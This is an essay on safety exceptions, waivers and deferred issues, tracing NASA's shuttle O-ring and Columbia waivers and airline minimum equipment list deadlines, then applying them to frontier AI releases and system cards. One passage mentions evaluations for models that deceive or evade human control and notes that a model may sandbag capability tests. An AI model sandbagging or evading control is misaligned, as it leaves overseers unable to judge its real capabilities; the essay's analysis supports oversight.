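# Expiring waivers, exception registers and limits on deferred safety issues

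## What safety exceptions are and why they pile up

A safety exception is a recorded decision to go ahead with something risky although a safety requirement is unmet or a safety issue is unresolved. Airlines make such decisions daily. Suppose an airliner lands with a broken landing light and the airport has no spare. According to Airbus' *A Recall on the Correct Use of the MEL*, a shortage of parts can make it unfeasible to fix a fault before the next scheduled flight, but the aircraft may still leave if the operator's minimum equipment list (MEL), which the regulator approves, allows for that fault. *Minimum Equipment List (MEL) Requirements* (1991), a rule issued by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, includes among its examples a landing light, which isn't needed by day. The FAA wrote that the list exists to permit operation "for a minimum period of time until repairs can be accomplished",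 so the airline must still fix the light.

A comparable case in AI is less clearly documented. On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in two forms, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, which it sells at a much higher price to people who want maximum performance. Thinking had a published report on its safety tests, but Pro had none of its own, and Mahajan and a co-author (2026), in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, could find no public sign of any safety test on it. They later corrected this in part, because Pro is probably the Thinking model with extra computing power and some software around it, so the tests on Thinking are also evidence about Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* made the same argument about an earlier pair, calling the base model's results "strong proxies" and giving this as the reason the tests were not rerun in the Pro setting. Yet OpenAI did measure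 GPT-5 Pro separately on biology, because extra computing can raise scores and the model was already near OpenAI's "High" threshold there. Mahajan and the co-author could not establish whether anyone did the same for GPT-5.4 Pro. The decision may have been sound, but they found nothing for Pro like the airline's entry, which names the fault and gives a date for the repair.

### Waivers, deferrals, accepted risks and broken rules

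Terms for safety exceptions vary, even within one agency. In NASA's software rules, a written release from a requirement is a "deviation" if the project gets it before the requirement comes under formal change control, and a "waiver" if it gets it afterwards. *Waiver Process*, an older NASA briefing, reserves "exception" for permanent relief from a rule that does not apply, and adds that "too hard, expensive, or time consuming" is no reason to call a rule inapplicable. It is simpler to call all of these exceptions and sort them by what the organisation still has to do.

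A waiver sets a requirement aside, with or without an end date. A deferral postpones a repair, a test or an answer that is still required, as with the landing light. OpenAI granted itself something like a waiver if it judged that Pro needed no tests of its own, or a deferral if it meant to run them later. An accepted risk is a judgement that the remaining danger is tolerable, and it leaves no work outstanding. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) recounts in *Theorizing disaster* that NASA had a written procedure for such judgements before the first space shuttle flew. Under it, engineers did everything they could to make each component safe and then had to determine whether the residual risk was acceptable. Plain rule-breaking has no authorisation and usually no record.

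These categories can overlap. A deferral that nobody returns to is in practice an accepted risk, even though nobody made the judgement that accepting a risk should involve.

Some exceptions are reasonable. NASA's current directive, *Requesting Relief from Agency Mission Assurance Requirements* (2021), describes such requests as "both an expected and accepted part of establishing proper requirements". People who write a rule cannot foresee every case, and a rule without exceptions can cause problems of its own. Until 1991, for example, certain single-engine commercial aircraft in the US could not use a minimum equipment list, so every installed instrument, including optional ones, had to work on every flight. The FAA suspected that this had led some operators to put off buying optional equipment that would have improved safety, presumably because a fault in any extra instrument could ground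 the plane.

People who cannot avoid an absolute rule in that way may just ignore it. Schneier, in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, repeats John Banja's list of seven factors that wear down standards in healthcare, and the first is "The rules are stupid and inefficient!" When a worker quietly skips an absurd rule, there is no record of it, as there would be with a formal exception.

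### How acceptance becomes normal

A reasonable exception can be the first of many. Vaughan developed the standard account of how this happens while studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. She expected to find misconduct. A presidential commission had found that NASA flew for years with damage to the rubber O-rings that sealed its booster rockets, and had apparently broken its own rules to do so. In the thirteenth month of her study, Vaughan checked the three most controversial violations against NASA's procedures and found that the managers had followed the rules. The commission's members had thought "waive" meant "ignore", but at NASA a waiver was a signed document that followed an extra review and an engineering risk assessment.

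Vaughan called what she had found the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. Engineers find damage that the design did not predict and treat it as a sign of danger. They analyse it, conclude that the part can tolerate that much, and formally accept the risk. Once the vehicle has flown and returned, the accepted amount of damage becomes an engineering standard, and the decision, in Vaughan's words, "became a precedent for future decisions to fly with recurring anomalies". Reviewers then compare new damage with the level accepted at the last review, so the standard can move far from the original prediction without anyone proposing to change it.

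Nobody noticed, partly because of how the evidence arrived. *System Effects*, a later chapter by Vaughan that compares Challenger with the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia, describes some signals as mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, and the fix seemed to have worked. Other signals were weak, because they came from circumstances that looked unlikely to recur. Once damage was frequent, it became routine, a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted. Formal review did not correct the pattern, because senior reviewers depended on the project's own analysis. The lowest tier of review involved thick packages of charts and day-long arguments, but the top tier involved only two pages and ten minutes. People who had followed every rule were convinced that they had done everything possible for safety.

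Richard Feynman, the physicist on the commission, put it more harshly, saying that NASA was playing Russian roulette, launching again because it had got away with it last time. Vaughan rejects this, arguing that the engineers did real analysis after each flight and agreed with their managers about the result. If managers gambled, an agency can replace them, but if Vaughan is right, careful and honest people will do the same again unless something outside their own judgement makes them reconsider. NASA did transfer or retire the managers responsible after Challenger, and then repeated the pattern with Columbia, which favours Vaughan's reading.

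One weakness of the theory is that it relies on working backwards from accidents. More than 700 shuttle parts had the same worst-case rating as the boosters, and the phrase "acceptable risk" appeared on the charts for other components throughout the programme. Very few of those acceptances ended in disaster. Normalization therefore explains how a bad exception survives, but it is a poor guide to which exceptions are bad. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) concede that their own historical cases show how the process works, not how often it ends in failure. They claim that at AI companies, each generation of models released without catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next. That seems plausible, though much of the support for it is resemblance to older disasters.

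Exceptions also accumulate because they are quick to open but take parts, people and time to close. Airbus' *Closing MEL Items* names supply disruption and a lack of qualified mechanics as causes of late repairs. More aircraft then depart with outstanding faults, which increases the exposure to several failures at once. Problems that cost no money also tend to get less attention. A manager on the shuttle boosters told Vaughan that parachute faults took up far more of the day than eroding O-rings, because a booster that sank was expensive, while the O-rings "didn't have serious economic consequences".

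### What brings an exception back

A regime that resists this drift has to return old decisions to somebody's desk even when nobody feels alarmed. Its parts are simple enough to list:

- A record of each exception, kept in one central list (an exception register), lets people outside the project see what is open and count it.
- An owner is the named person who has to answer for the issue, including after the team that opened it has moved on to other work.
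- A clock gives the exception an expiry date, on which it lapses unless someone acts. The burden of making a case then falls on whoever wants to continue.
- A limit on extension restricts how often, how far or by whose authority anyone may move the date. Without it an expiry date is just an appointment to sign the same form again.
- A consequence at expiry follows automatically when the date passes. The aircraft stays on the ground, for example, whether or not anyone is worried about it that morning.
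- A cap limits how many exceptions, or how much total risk, may be open at once. It is there for the accumulation that case-by-case decisions miss.

A compensating measure is a temporary protection used while an issue stays open, such as flying an aircraft without a landing light only in the daytime. Closure is the entry that records an issue as resolved. The unit of deferral is what the exception and its deadline apply to, which might be a part, a whole vehicle or a version of a model. The choice of unit can determine whether the deadline ever arrives, because a deadline set for one version may no longer apply when the next version replaces it.

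Real regimes for granting safety exceptions are often incomplete. A request under the NASA directive must explain why relief is needed, how it changes the risk and what alternate actions will manage that risk. Where human safety is at stake, the people who would bear the risk must formally agree to it. These requirements produce a good record, but on timing the request need only state "when and whether compliance will be achieved", so it may say that compliance will never be achieved. The directive itself expires on 21 December 2026, but it sets no expiration date for the relief that officials grant under it.

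Barkett and colleagues argue that new rules and compliance requirements are unlikely to be enough on their own, because normalization operates through rule-following. This is a reason to doubt the whole approach, since a register is one more set of forms, and people can fill in forms while drifting into unsafe practice. The objection applies most to records and owners, and less to an automatic consequence, which does not depend on anyone recognising a danger, although people can still switch it off.

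### How developers test and release an AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. After training it, the developer runs tests, usually called evaluations or "evals". Some measure whether the model could help a person do serious harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Others check for deception or signs that the model would evade human control. Staff and outside specialists also attack the model to find ways past its defences, which is known as red-teaming. Meanwhile, the developer builds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and adding filters to block them. The company then decides whether to release the model or stop, as OpenAI did in the case discussed in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*.

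A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), a typical example, covers malicious use, loss of control, and the model's capabilities in three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; and harmful manipulation. xAI assessed those capabilities under its safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do about them. Developers write these frameworks themselves and can rewrite them. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework but urges the company to reverse a "walk-back on pause commitments" in version 3.0.

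Readers of a system card have to take much of it on trust. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that no outsider can confirm that the tested system is the one the public is using. Often, developers publish no safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, and found published safety results for 31 of them, nine of which had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested others in private.

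Test results also need a standard to be compared against. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* describes one group of tests as primarily a check for regressions, where a new model does worse than earlier ones. A more substantial decline in the most safety-relevant categories would have led OpenAI to investigate further. This is a sensible use of a test, but like the O-ring reviews, it compares results with the last accepted level, so a series of small declines could pass.

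Several kinds of issue can still be open on release day. The developer may not have run a test, or may have run it only on a related model. It may have a result that nobody can interpret. When a model scores low on a test of dangerous skills, for example, testers cannot always tell whether it lacks the skill or held back (known as sandbagging). A safeguard may be unfinished. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports the view of Alan Chan and Sam Manning that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". An outside reviewer may also have raised a problem and received no answer. Barkett and colleagues observe that companies may document red-team findings without giving them any authority to change the outcome.

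Some deferred safety issues are harder to set a deadline for than a broken landing light, which the airline knows a new lamp will fix. A developer can set a date for running a test or writing a reply, but nobody may yet know how to resolve an ambiguous result. In that case, an expiry date can only force a new decision about whether to keep the model in use while the result remains unclear.

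## Waivers with no end date: the Space Shuttle

NASA recorded its exceptions in writing, so one of them can be traced from its approval to an accident. Each shuttle launched with two solid rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. At each joint between segments, a primary rubber O-ring had to hold in the burning gas, with a secondary O-ring behind it as a backup in case it leaked. Most of what is known about the paperwork comes from the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers.

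### How the joint lost its backup on paper

Engineers had reason to doubt the backup years before the first flight. In a 1977 test, they filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of an ignited motor, and the joint opened, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He drafted two more memos, which his branch chief signed and sent to superiors in 1978 and 1979, but the commission found no reply.

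In November 1980 NASA nevertheless classified the joint as Criticality 1R (R for redundancy), meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup. The classification appeared on the Critical Items List, NASA's register of components whose failure could have grave consequences, but NASA noted in the same entry that nobody could verify the backup once the motor passed about 40 percent of its maximum expected pressure. Arnold Aldrich, who later managed the shuttle programme, told the commission that, given that wording, he would have classified the joint as Criticality 1, meaning it had no backup.

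More tests in 1982 convinced Marshall's managers, and on 17 December they removed the R. The new entry listed the effect of a leak as "Loss of mission, vehicle and crew". The joint therefore no longer met a 1977 rule that most flight systems must be at least "fail-safe", meaning they could suffer one failure and still end the mission successfully. NASA waived the rule instead of redesigning the joint or suspending flights until it had done so.

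The approval involved little debate. According to the Rogers Commission, Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, chaired the Marshall board that approved the new classification in January 1983. Glynn Lunney, then the shuttle programme manager in Houston, approved it next. He had written agreement from some Houston offices and had spoken to Mulloy by telephone, but the commission noted that he did not convene the board responsible for programme requirements. Michael Weeks signed the waiver at headquarters on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Aldrich and a colleague said in interviews that NASA approved the waiver so that this flight could go ahead. Weeks denied this. He recalled that people in the programme thought of the booster as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had in the program".

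The people who approved the waiver seem to have thought the problem was less serious than the form stated. Lunney testified that he had assumed both seals would work except in the rare case where a joint's parts fitted together badly. Mulloy thought the same, but neither the Critical Items List nor the waiver contained that qualification. Some documents at Thiokol and Marshall still listed the joint as 1R long after the change. The commission describes no end date for the waiver and no repair that the waiver required.

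### An action item 15 months late

Hot gas first eroded an O-ring in flight in November 1981, but Marshall did not enter the damage in its problem-tracking system. It opened a record after a flight in February 1984 came back with two damaged rings. An entry that March gave the greatest possible erosion as 0.090 inches. The erosion was deemed "not a constraint to future launches" because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a laboratory test, which left a margin of about 5 percent.

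On 5 April 1984, headquarters sent Mulloy an action item, a formal request to review how the joints were sealing, due on 30 May. This deferral had an owner and a deadline, which is more than the 1983 waiver had. Thiokol sent a plan of work in early May, but the final response was a briefing at headquarters on 19 August 1985, nearly 15 months after the due date. Missing the deadline had no set consequence, so launches continued, and eight shuttle missions flew between the due date and the briefing. The closeout document for the action item is dated 20 February 1986, about three weeks after the Challenger accident.

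One of those eight flights, in January 1985, launched with its O-rings at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest so far, and for the first time heat reached a secondary ring. Thiokol warned that low temperature had made this more likely. The warning appeared in an 18-page briefing at Marshall, but by the top level of review the briefing had been cut to a one-page chart that didn't mention temperature. The chart listed the risk as acceptable partly because of "redundancy", which NASA had officially stopped claiming for the joint more than two years earlier.

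### A constraint that one manager could set and waive

In June 1985 Thiokol took apart a joint from an April flight and found that the primary ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum, and had begun to erode the secondary ring too. Mulloy and Marshall's problem committee responded by placing a launch constraint on the shuttle. The damaged joint was at the booster's nozzle, whereas Challenger's later failure was in a field joint, between two segments of the casing. A constraint on either joint could have prevented the accident if it had grounded the shuttle, but this one did not.

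A 1980 Marshall letter made every open problem in the most serious classes a launch constraint until engineers had found a way to stop it recurring and determined when the fix would take effect. The only exception was for problems where there was "sufficient rationale" to conclude that they would not occur on the coming flight.

Mulloy gave the commission a different definition, testifying that a constraint "means that we have to address the observations". When Rogers asked whether addressing them meant thinking about them, Mulloy said no, it meant presenting data at the flight readiness review, the series of meetings before each launch. The data had to show whether the latest damage was "within our experience base" and whether the earlier analysis still held. Brian Russell, an engineering manager at Thiokol, thought a constraint meant that a launch could not proceed until everyone agreed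 that the problem was under control. He had not realised that there was a formal constraint on this problem.

Under the 1980 rule, managers had to conclude that the problem would not happen again, whereas Mulloy's definition allowed it to happen on every flight, provided that it was no worse than what they had already seen and analysed. Mulloy waived the constraint for each of the next six flights, and nozzle O-rings eroded on four of them.

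Mulloy had an engineering argument. Before each flight, technicians tested the joints for leaks with compressed air, and Mulloy concluded that a test at 100 pounds per square inch had let the protective putty in the joint hide a bad seal. Technicians tested later nozzle joints at 200 pounds, which would expose a bad seal. This was a real change and might have satisfied the 1980 rule for that failure. But the air also blew holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the O-rings. The share of flights with nozzle O-ring damage was 12 percent when the nozzle test pressure was 50 pounds, 56 percent at 100 pounds and 88 percent at 200 pounds. Mulloy agreed in testimony that the test was one cause of the holes.

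Unlike the 1983 waiver, each of Mulloy's waivers covered a single flight, so the exceptions came up for decision every few weeks, but this made no difference to the outcome. Mulloy had imposed the constraint and also decided whether to lift it, and he judged each case by a standard that changed with the damage. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked why there was no constraint on the field joint, since the nozzle failure had discredited a similar analysis. "I haven't really thought about it," Mulloy answered. He then suggested that the field joints had always sealed and had already been getting the stronger test.

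NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints, which were problems that counted as reasons not to launch, to the programme office in Houston. But the Rogers Commission found that Aldrich in Houston and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters, were unaware of both the constraint and the six waivers when they reviewed Challenger for launch. Headquarters did know about the damage. A readiness review there in July 1985 had covered the nozzle failure, and the August briefing listed every earlier case of erosion before concluding that it was safe to keep flying. The commission judged this briefing detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight.

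### The false closure

In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close old problems, particularly those open for six months or more. Closure normally meant that engineers had made and verified a fix. A Thiokol task force was still looking for one when Russell wrote a memo giving 17 reasons to close the O-ring problems. Some of these reasons were plans for future tests. Thiokol's project director forwarded the request to NASA, noting that the problem would not be fully resolved for some time. When Rogers asked why anyone would close a problem at that point, Russell said he had done it because he was asked to.

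Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request. But the staff who ran the tracking system had logged "contractor closure received" on 18 December and then, on 23 January 1986, "problem is considered closed". Mulloy called this an error by "the people who do the problem assessment system". A quality officer used the system at each readiness review to remind managers of open problems. Lawrence Wear, who worked under Mulloy, said that no reminder came before Challenger's flight because the system showed the problem as closed.

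That explanation does not quite fit the dates, because the top-level readiness review took place on 15 January, eight days before the entry that declared the problem closed. Either the staff had already treated the December entry as a closure, or the reminder failed for some other reason. The commission also found no mention of the constraint or its waivers in the briefing papers for earlier reviews, when the record was still open. The false closure therefore probably hid very little that senior managers would otherwise have seen, but it meant that no waiver was recorded for Challenger's launch on 28 January.

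### Were the rules broken, or were they bad rules?

The Rogers Commission treated this history as a breakdown. It described a "strange sequence of six consecutive launch constraint waivers" and criticised NASA for continuing to track only anomalies outside previous experience, which could let major problems drop out of the reporting system. If that diagnosis is right, the remedy is mostly better enforcement. Marshall should have reported the constraint to Houston, recorded each waiver where others could see it, and closed the problem only after a verified fix.

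Vaughan's account of normalization assumes the opposite, that the managers had followed NASA's rules. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan points out that engineers could not monitor the O-rings in flight and had to wait for the hardware to come back. This may be why Mulloy took a constraint to mean a review of data from earlier flights. If Vaughan is right, stricter enforcement of the rules would have produced the same six waivers with better documentation. NASA would have needed different rules, such as a limit on consecutive waivers or a requirement that someone outside the project make the decision.

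Each side is right about part of the record. Mulloy claimed "ultimate responsibility" for the boosters' launch readiness, and the commission called the six waivers strange rather than forbidden, which fits Vaughan's account. But the failure to tell Houston broke a written requirement, and Mulloy and Wear themselves called the closure an error. Enforcing the existing rules would therefore have made the constraint visible, although only a new rule could have taken the decision away from Mulloy. It is hard to know whether visibility would have been enough, since headquarters heard the full history of the erosion in August 1985 and the shuttle flew again eight days later.

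### 3,233 waivers

NASA redesigned the field joint and resumed flights after almost three years. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the Critical Items List tracked 5,396 hazards, of which 4,222 were in the most critical classes, 1 and 1R, where a failure would mean the loss of the orbiter and crew. NASA had accepted the risk and granted waivers for 3,233 of those 4,222, about three in four. More than 36 percent of the waivers had gone ten years without a review.

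These numbers may not be as bad as they sound. NASA granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a component on the list, and every spacecraft has some parts that cannot have a backup. In Time's *Did NASA Waive Safety?*, one board member said of the waivers that "a lot of these are legitimate", while others were "things you've learned to live with". The missing reviews are better evidence of a problem than the number of waivers, because without reviews a manager had little way to tell the two kinds apart.

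The database did not help much. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that only the most expert users could work effectively with the section on waivers, and called a system with so many entries "exceedingly difficult to manage". The database was also incomplete, because staff added a foam strike only if the programme had formally declared it an in-flight anomaly. Anyone searching for a trend would have found only some of the cases.

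NASA had heard much of this before. In 1988 a committee that reviewed the shuttle's risk management after Challenger said that waiver decisions were subjective, with few formal criteria for approval or rejection. It also thought that the written reasons for keeping a component were biased towards proving the design safe, "sometimes ignoring significant evidence to the contrary". Thiokol had written a document of this type to justify the booster joint. In 2000 the Shuttle Independent Assessment Team reported deficiencies in the systems for tracking problems and waivers. It warned that the number of waivers and the way NASA approved them hid the accepted risks from the managers deciding on a launch.

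The waiver backlog is weaker evidence about what destroyed Columbia. The 1977 fail-safe rule had exempted the thermal protection system, the part of the shuttle that the foam damaged, and the board explained NASA's acceptance of foam strikes mainly by pointing to flight reviews and a poor hazard report. Foam had hit a booster two shuttle missions before Columbia's final flight. At the readiness review for the next mission, managers restated old assessments and approved the launch on a rationale that one of them later called "lousy". That mission returned safely, and the review for Columbia did not discuss the strike, which suggests that an issue could drop out of review without anyone signing a waiver.

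### The purge of 2005

Kelly (2005), in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, reported that NASA reviewed all its waivers after the Columbia accident and reduced the total from nearly 6,000 to about 500 over two years. Many waivers were for parts that no longer flew or systems that engineers had redesigned. Others were duplicates, because a single type of problem could produce hundreds of waivers. *Independent Safety Group Tackles Launch Waivers for Discovery's Flight* gives the example of a 1970s rule that required a waiver for each piece of equipment that emitted electromagnetic interference. Wayne Hale, the programme's deputy manager, pointed out that even a watch emits some interference.

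Much of the reduction came from deleting records, and deleting the waiver for a part that no longer flies does not make the shuttle safer. Kelly's description of the result as 90 percent fewer known problems is therefore too generous. The deletions did make the list more useful to its readers. Hale said that without the "clutter and out-of-date paperwork", the remaining waivers would keep managers' attention on real problems. That seems right, and it also suggests that for years most of the register had made the important waivers harder to notice. Kelly could not find out how many of the remaining 500 concerned the most critical systems.

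NASA had already cleared out its waivers once, after Challenger, and most of those in force in 2003 had been in place since then. Because the waivers had no end date, any that survived one clean-up could stay until the next, and both clean-ups followed the loss of a crew.

Published counts of the critical waivers differ. Kelly's newspaper, Florida Today, reported in 2003 that Columbia had launched with 1,672 waivers of flaws in critical systems, about twice as many as Challenger. The board counted 3,233. Neither source explains the difference, but the newspaper may have left out the 1R items or counted documents where the board counted components. The figure of nearly 6,000 covers waivers of every kind, so it conflicts with neither count.

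### Taking waivers away from the programme

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the main fault lay in who granted the waivers. The shuttle programme controlled its own schedule, budget, technical requirements and waivers of those requirements, so a manager who refused a waiver might delay a launch that he or she was responsible for. The board compared this with SUBSAFE, the programme that the US Navy set up in 1963, two months after losing the submarine Thresher. SUBSAFE grants few waivers, and its programme managers cannot adjust a requirement without approval from both the organisation with final authority over it and the one that verifies compliance.

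The comparison is limited because the board chose organisations it already considered successful, and it acknowledged that they differed from NASA in size, complexity and mission. SUBSAFE has other advantages, such as requirements that crews and shipyards can meet and relative protection from budget pressure, so its record cannot show how much separate control of waivers contributes.

The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be "the sole waiver-granting authority for all technical standards". The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready for launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Under this arrangement, Mulloy could still have imposed the 1985 constraint, but he would have had to ask someone else to waive it.

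NASA set up an Independent Technical Authority in its chief engineer's office, which worked with shuttle managers on the purge. A task group that assessed NASA's preparations for returning to flight concluded, in a status report carried by SpaceRef, that NASA had met the intent of the board's management recommendations because the people approving waivers no longer faced the programme's budget and schedule pressures. Some members of the group were more critical. They wrote, in a text also published by SpaceRef, that NASA's leaders had concentrated on the 15 recommendations they had to meet before the next launch and missed chances to deal with the dysfunctional behaviour behind them.

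The recommendation changed who could grant a waiver but did not call for waivers to expire. An independent engineer may be harder to persuade than a project manager, but an open-ended waiver from either can go unreviewed for ten years.

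## Repair deadlines: the airline minimum equipment list

The idea of a minimum equipment list entered US airline rules in 1953, as the FAA noted in its 1991 rule. The safety exceptions that airlines make under the list today have expiry dates, unlike NASA's waivers for the shuttle.

The scheme starts from the rule that all equipment affecting an airliner's airworthiness must work. Under the FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), the current guidance for US airlines, an approved list counts as a change to the aircraft's certified design. The aircraft can therefore fly legally with a listed item broken, for a limited time and under set conditions. If the airline breaks a condition, the aircraft is no longer airworthy and cannot legally fly.

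### From the master list to the captain

The process usually begins during certification of a new aircraft type, when the manufacturer proposes a master list of items that could be out of service when the aircraft flies. A board of engineers, technical specialists and FAA inspectors then develops the final version. The list does not include wings, engines or landing gear. An airline that later wants to add newly installed equipment to the list has to tell the FAA what the item does, what takes over when it fails, how much extra work the failure gives the pilots and what "the next most critical failure" would be.

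Each airline then writes its own list, which an FAA inspector must approve. It can be stricter than the master list but not looser, and it must be more specific. For example, the master list may allow a distance-measuring instrument to be inoperative except where regulations require it. The airline cannot copy that wording and must write a specific limit, such as staying below 24,000 feet.

When a part fails, the crew or a mechanic records the fault in the aircraft's logbook. If the airline's list does not cover the item, someone has to repair it before take-off. If the list does cover it, a mechanic can defer the repair after deactivating the item and attaching a placard warning crews that it is out of service, according to *Minimum Equipment List (MEL)*, a guide from the US aviation trade association NATA. Deactivating the item might mean disconnecting a cable, or pulling a circuit breaker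 and fitting a collar so that nobody can push it back in.

Many entries also require compensating measures. The letter M marks a maintenance procedure, such as locking a valve shut, and O marks an operating procedure, which pilots usually carry out. The dispatcher, who plans the flight from the ground, has to allow for any resulting limits on altitude, weight, fuel or weather.

The captain can still refuse the aircraft. Under US rules the captain must determine that the flight can be made safely, and the dispatcher shares responsibility for releasing it. In 1991 airlines argued that pilots did not need the list because they could radio the maintenance staff. The FAA disagreed because a conversation might not give the pilot all the essential information, and it required crews to have direct access to the list before every flight. This makes refusal more practical, because a captain can check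 the conditions without relying on the people who deferred the repair.

### Deadlines and extensions

Every safety-related item on the list belongs to one of four repair categories. The table compares the extensions that airlines can grant themselves under the US and European schemes.

| Category | Time allowed for repair | US extension | European extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Set individually for each item | None | None |
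| B | 3 days | Once, up to 3 more days | Once, up to 3 more days |
| C | 10 days | Once, up to 10 more days | Once, up to 10 more days |
| D | 120 days | None | Once, up to 120 more days |

Repair limits set in days are counted in consecutive calendar days, including weekends but not the day the fault is recorded. If a pilot reports a category B fault at 10 a.m. on 26 January, the airline has until the end of 29 January to repair it. Category A limits can also be set in flights or flying hours, counted from when the airline defers the repair.

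A US airline must notify its FAA office within 24 hours of granting itself an extension, and the FAA may withdraw the privilege if it sees evidence of abuse. After that, only the FAA can approve more time, and it exceeds the usual limits only "in rare cases". For category A and D items, an airline must ask the FAA even for a first extension. The circular is non-binding guidance, but the main limits on repair times and extensions are also in the operations specification, the document in which the FAA authorises an airline to use its list.

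The European rules, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, allow extensions for more items but restrict the reasons for them. Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA)'s *ORO.MLR.105 Minimum equipment list*, an airline can also extend category D repairs, so a repair due in 120 days could take 240. However, it can use an extension only when events beyond its control have prevented the repair, and never as its normal way of managing repairs. The FAA's circular sets no such test for the first extension. The CAA must approve the airline's extension procedure in advance, and the airline must report each extension. According to the CAA's *AMC1 ORO.MLR.105(f) Minimum equipment list*, the airline must also tell the CAA who controls extensions, and the staff who authorise them need suitable training.

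Some regulators also ask for the history of the fault. The Oman CAA's *Application for Rectification Interval Extension (R.I.E)* (2026), a form for airlines seeking more time, has boxes for the original due date, any previous extension and the reason for the delay. The first reason listed is a shortage of parts.

### One fault, from logbook to grounding

A sample category C entry from EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, covers aircraft with more than one autopilot and requires one working autopilot. Any others may be inoperative if a mechanic has deactivated them and the planned flight does not require them. Suppose a US airline's list has the same entry, and one of the two autopilots on an airliner fails.

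- **2 March, 4 p.m.** The captain records the fault. A mechanic traces it to a failed computer, but the airline has no spare. The mechanic deactivates the faulty autopilot, attaches a placard and defers the repair. The dispatcher stops assigning the aircraft to flights that need both autopilots, such as those that may have to land in very poor visibility.
- **3 March.** The ten-day clock starts. The repair is due by the end of 12 March.
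- **9 March.** The supplier reports that the new computer will not arrive until 24 March.
- **12 March.** A maintenance manager uses the airline's single extension, which moves the deadline to the end of 22 March, and notifies the FAA within 24 hours.
- **23 March.** The computer has not arrived, so the aircraft may not take off.

By then the aircraft has flown for 20 days on one autopilot, perhaps without any trouble. That record does not entitle the airline to a twenty-first day, although on the shuttle a similar record became an argument for another flight. A manager could ask the FAA for more time, but if the FAA refuses, the aircraft stays on the ground until the airline fits the new part.

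The airline could avoid this by finding a computer sooner, perhaps by borrowing one. The FAA expects the airline's programme for managing deferrals to include a way to ensure that parts are available, and expects a supervisor to review the reason for each delay and the estimated repair date. The deadline therefore puts pressure on the people who buy and move parts, who might otherwise have little reason to hurry for an aircraft that is still flying.

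### Why the deadline is hard to argue with

Each shuttle flight was already scheduled when Lawrence Mulloy decided whether it could go ahead despite O-ring damage. An airline manager with an expired deferral has much less to decide, because the board that wrote the master list set the time limit for repair before the fault occurred, and its members had no stake in that particular flight.

Commercial interests can influence the master lists, because the manufacturer proposes the first version and airlines can petition for additions. NATA also describes an industry group that helps the FAA develop its policy on these lists. But these discussions concern a type of aircraft in general, and they are slow. NATA reports complaints that airlines' lists have sat in FAA offices for up to a year without action, so a manager could hardly get a list changed in time for that evening's flight.

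An item that affects airworthiness and is not on the list has to work, even if the airline's own engineers think the risk of deferring its repair is small. EASA makes an exception for equipment unrelated to safety, such as passenger entertainment. A US airline can run a separate programme for non-essential equipment, but the programme cannot include parts of a listed item.

Airlines can get permission to postpone scheduled maintenance by up to 10 percent, to a maximum of 500 flying hours, when something unforeseen happens. The FAA's *OpSpec/MSpec D076, Short-Term Escalation Authorization* (2020), which set out the terms, explicitly excludes minimum equipment list deadlines, so airlines cannot use this permission to extend them. Mechanics can spend the deferral period diagnosing a fault, but this does not extend the deadline, which still depends on the repair category, according to the FAA's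 *Operator Use of Engineering Change Authorizations (EA), Engineering Change Orders (EO)* (2021).

The deadline can still fail if nobody enforces it. An expired deferral makes it illegal to fly the aircraft but doesn't physically prevent it, so the aircraft can stay in service if nobody checks the date, or if someone resets the deadline by closing the entry and opening another. AIN (2012) reported an FAA allegation that Delta made 884 flights in an Airbus A320 with a broken cockpit floodlight socket between May 2010 and January 2011. That is over seven months, longer than even category D allows. The FAA proposed a penalty of $300,000, or about $340 per flight, which is probably much less than the cost of cancelling a flight.

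### Several broken items at once

The scheme is weaker when an aircraft has several faults, although an entry can rule out some combinations in advance by requiring that another item be working. The FAA also asks applicants to consider what would happen if the next most critical failure occurred during the flight.

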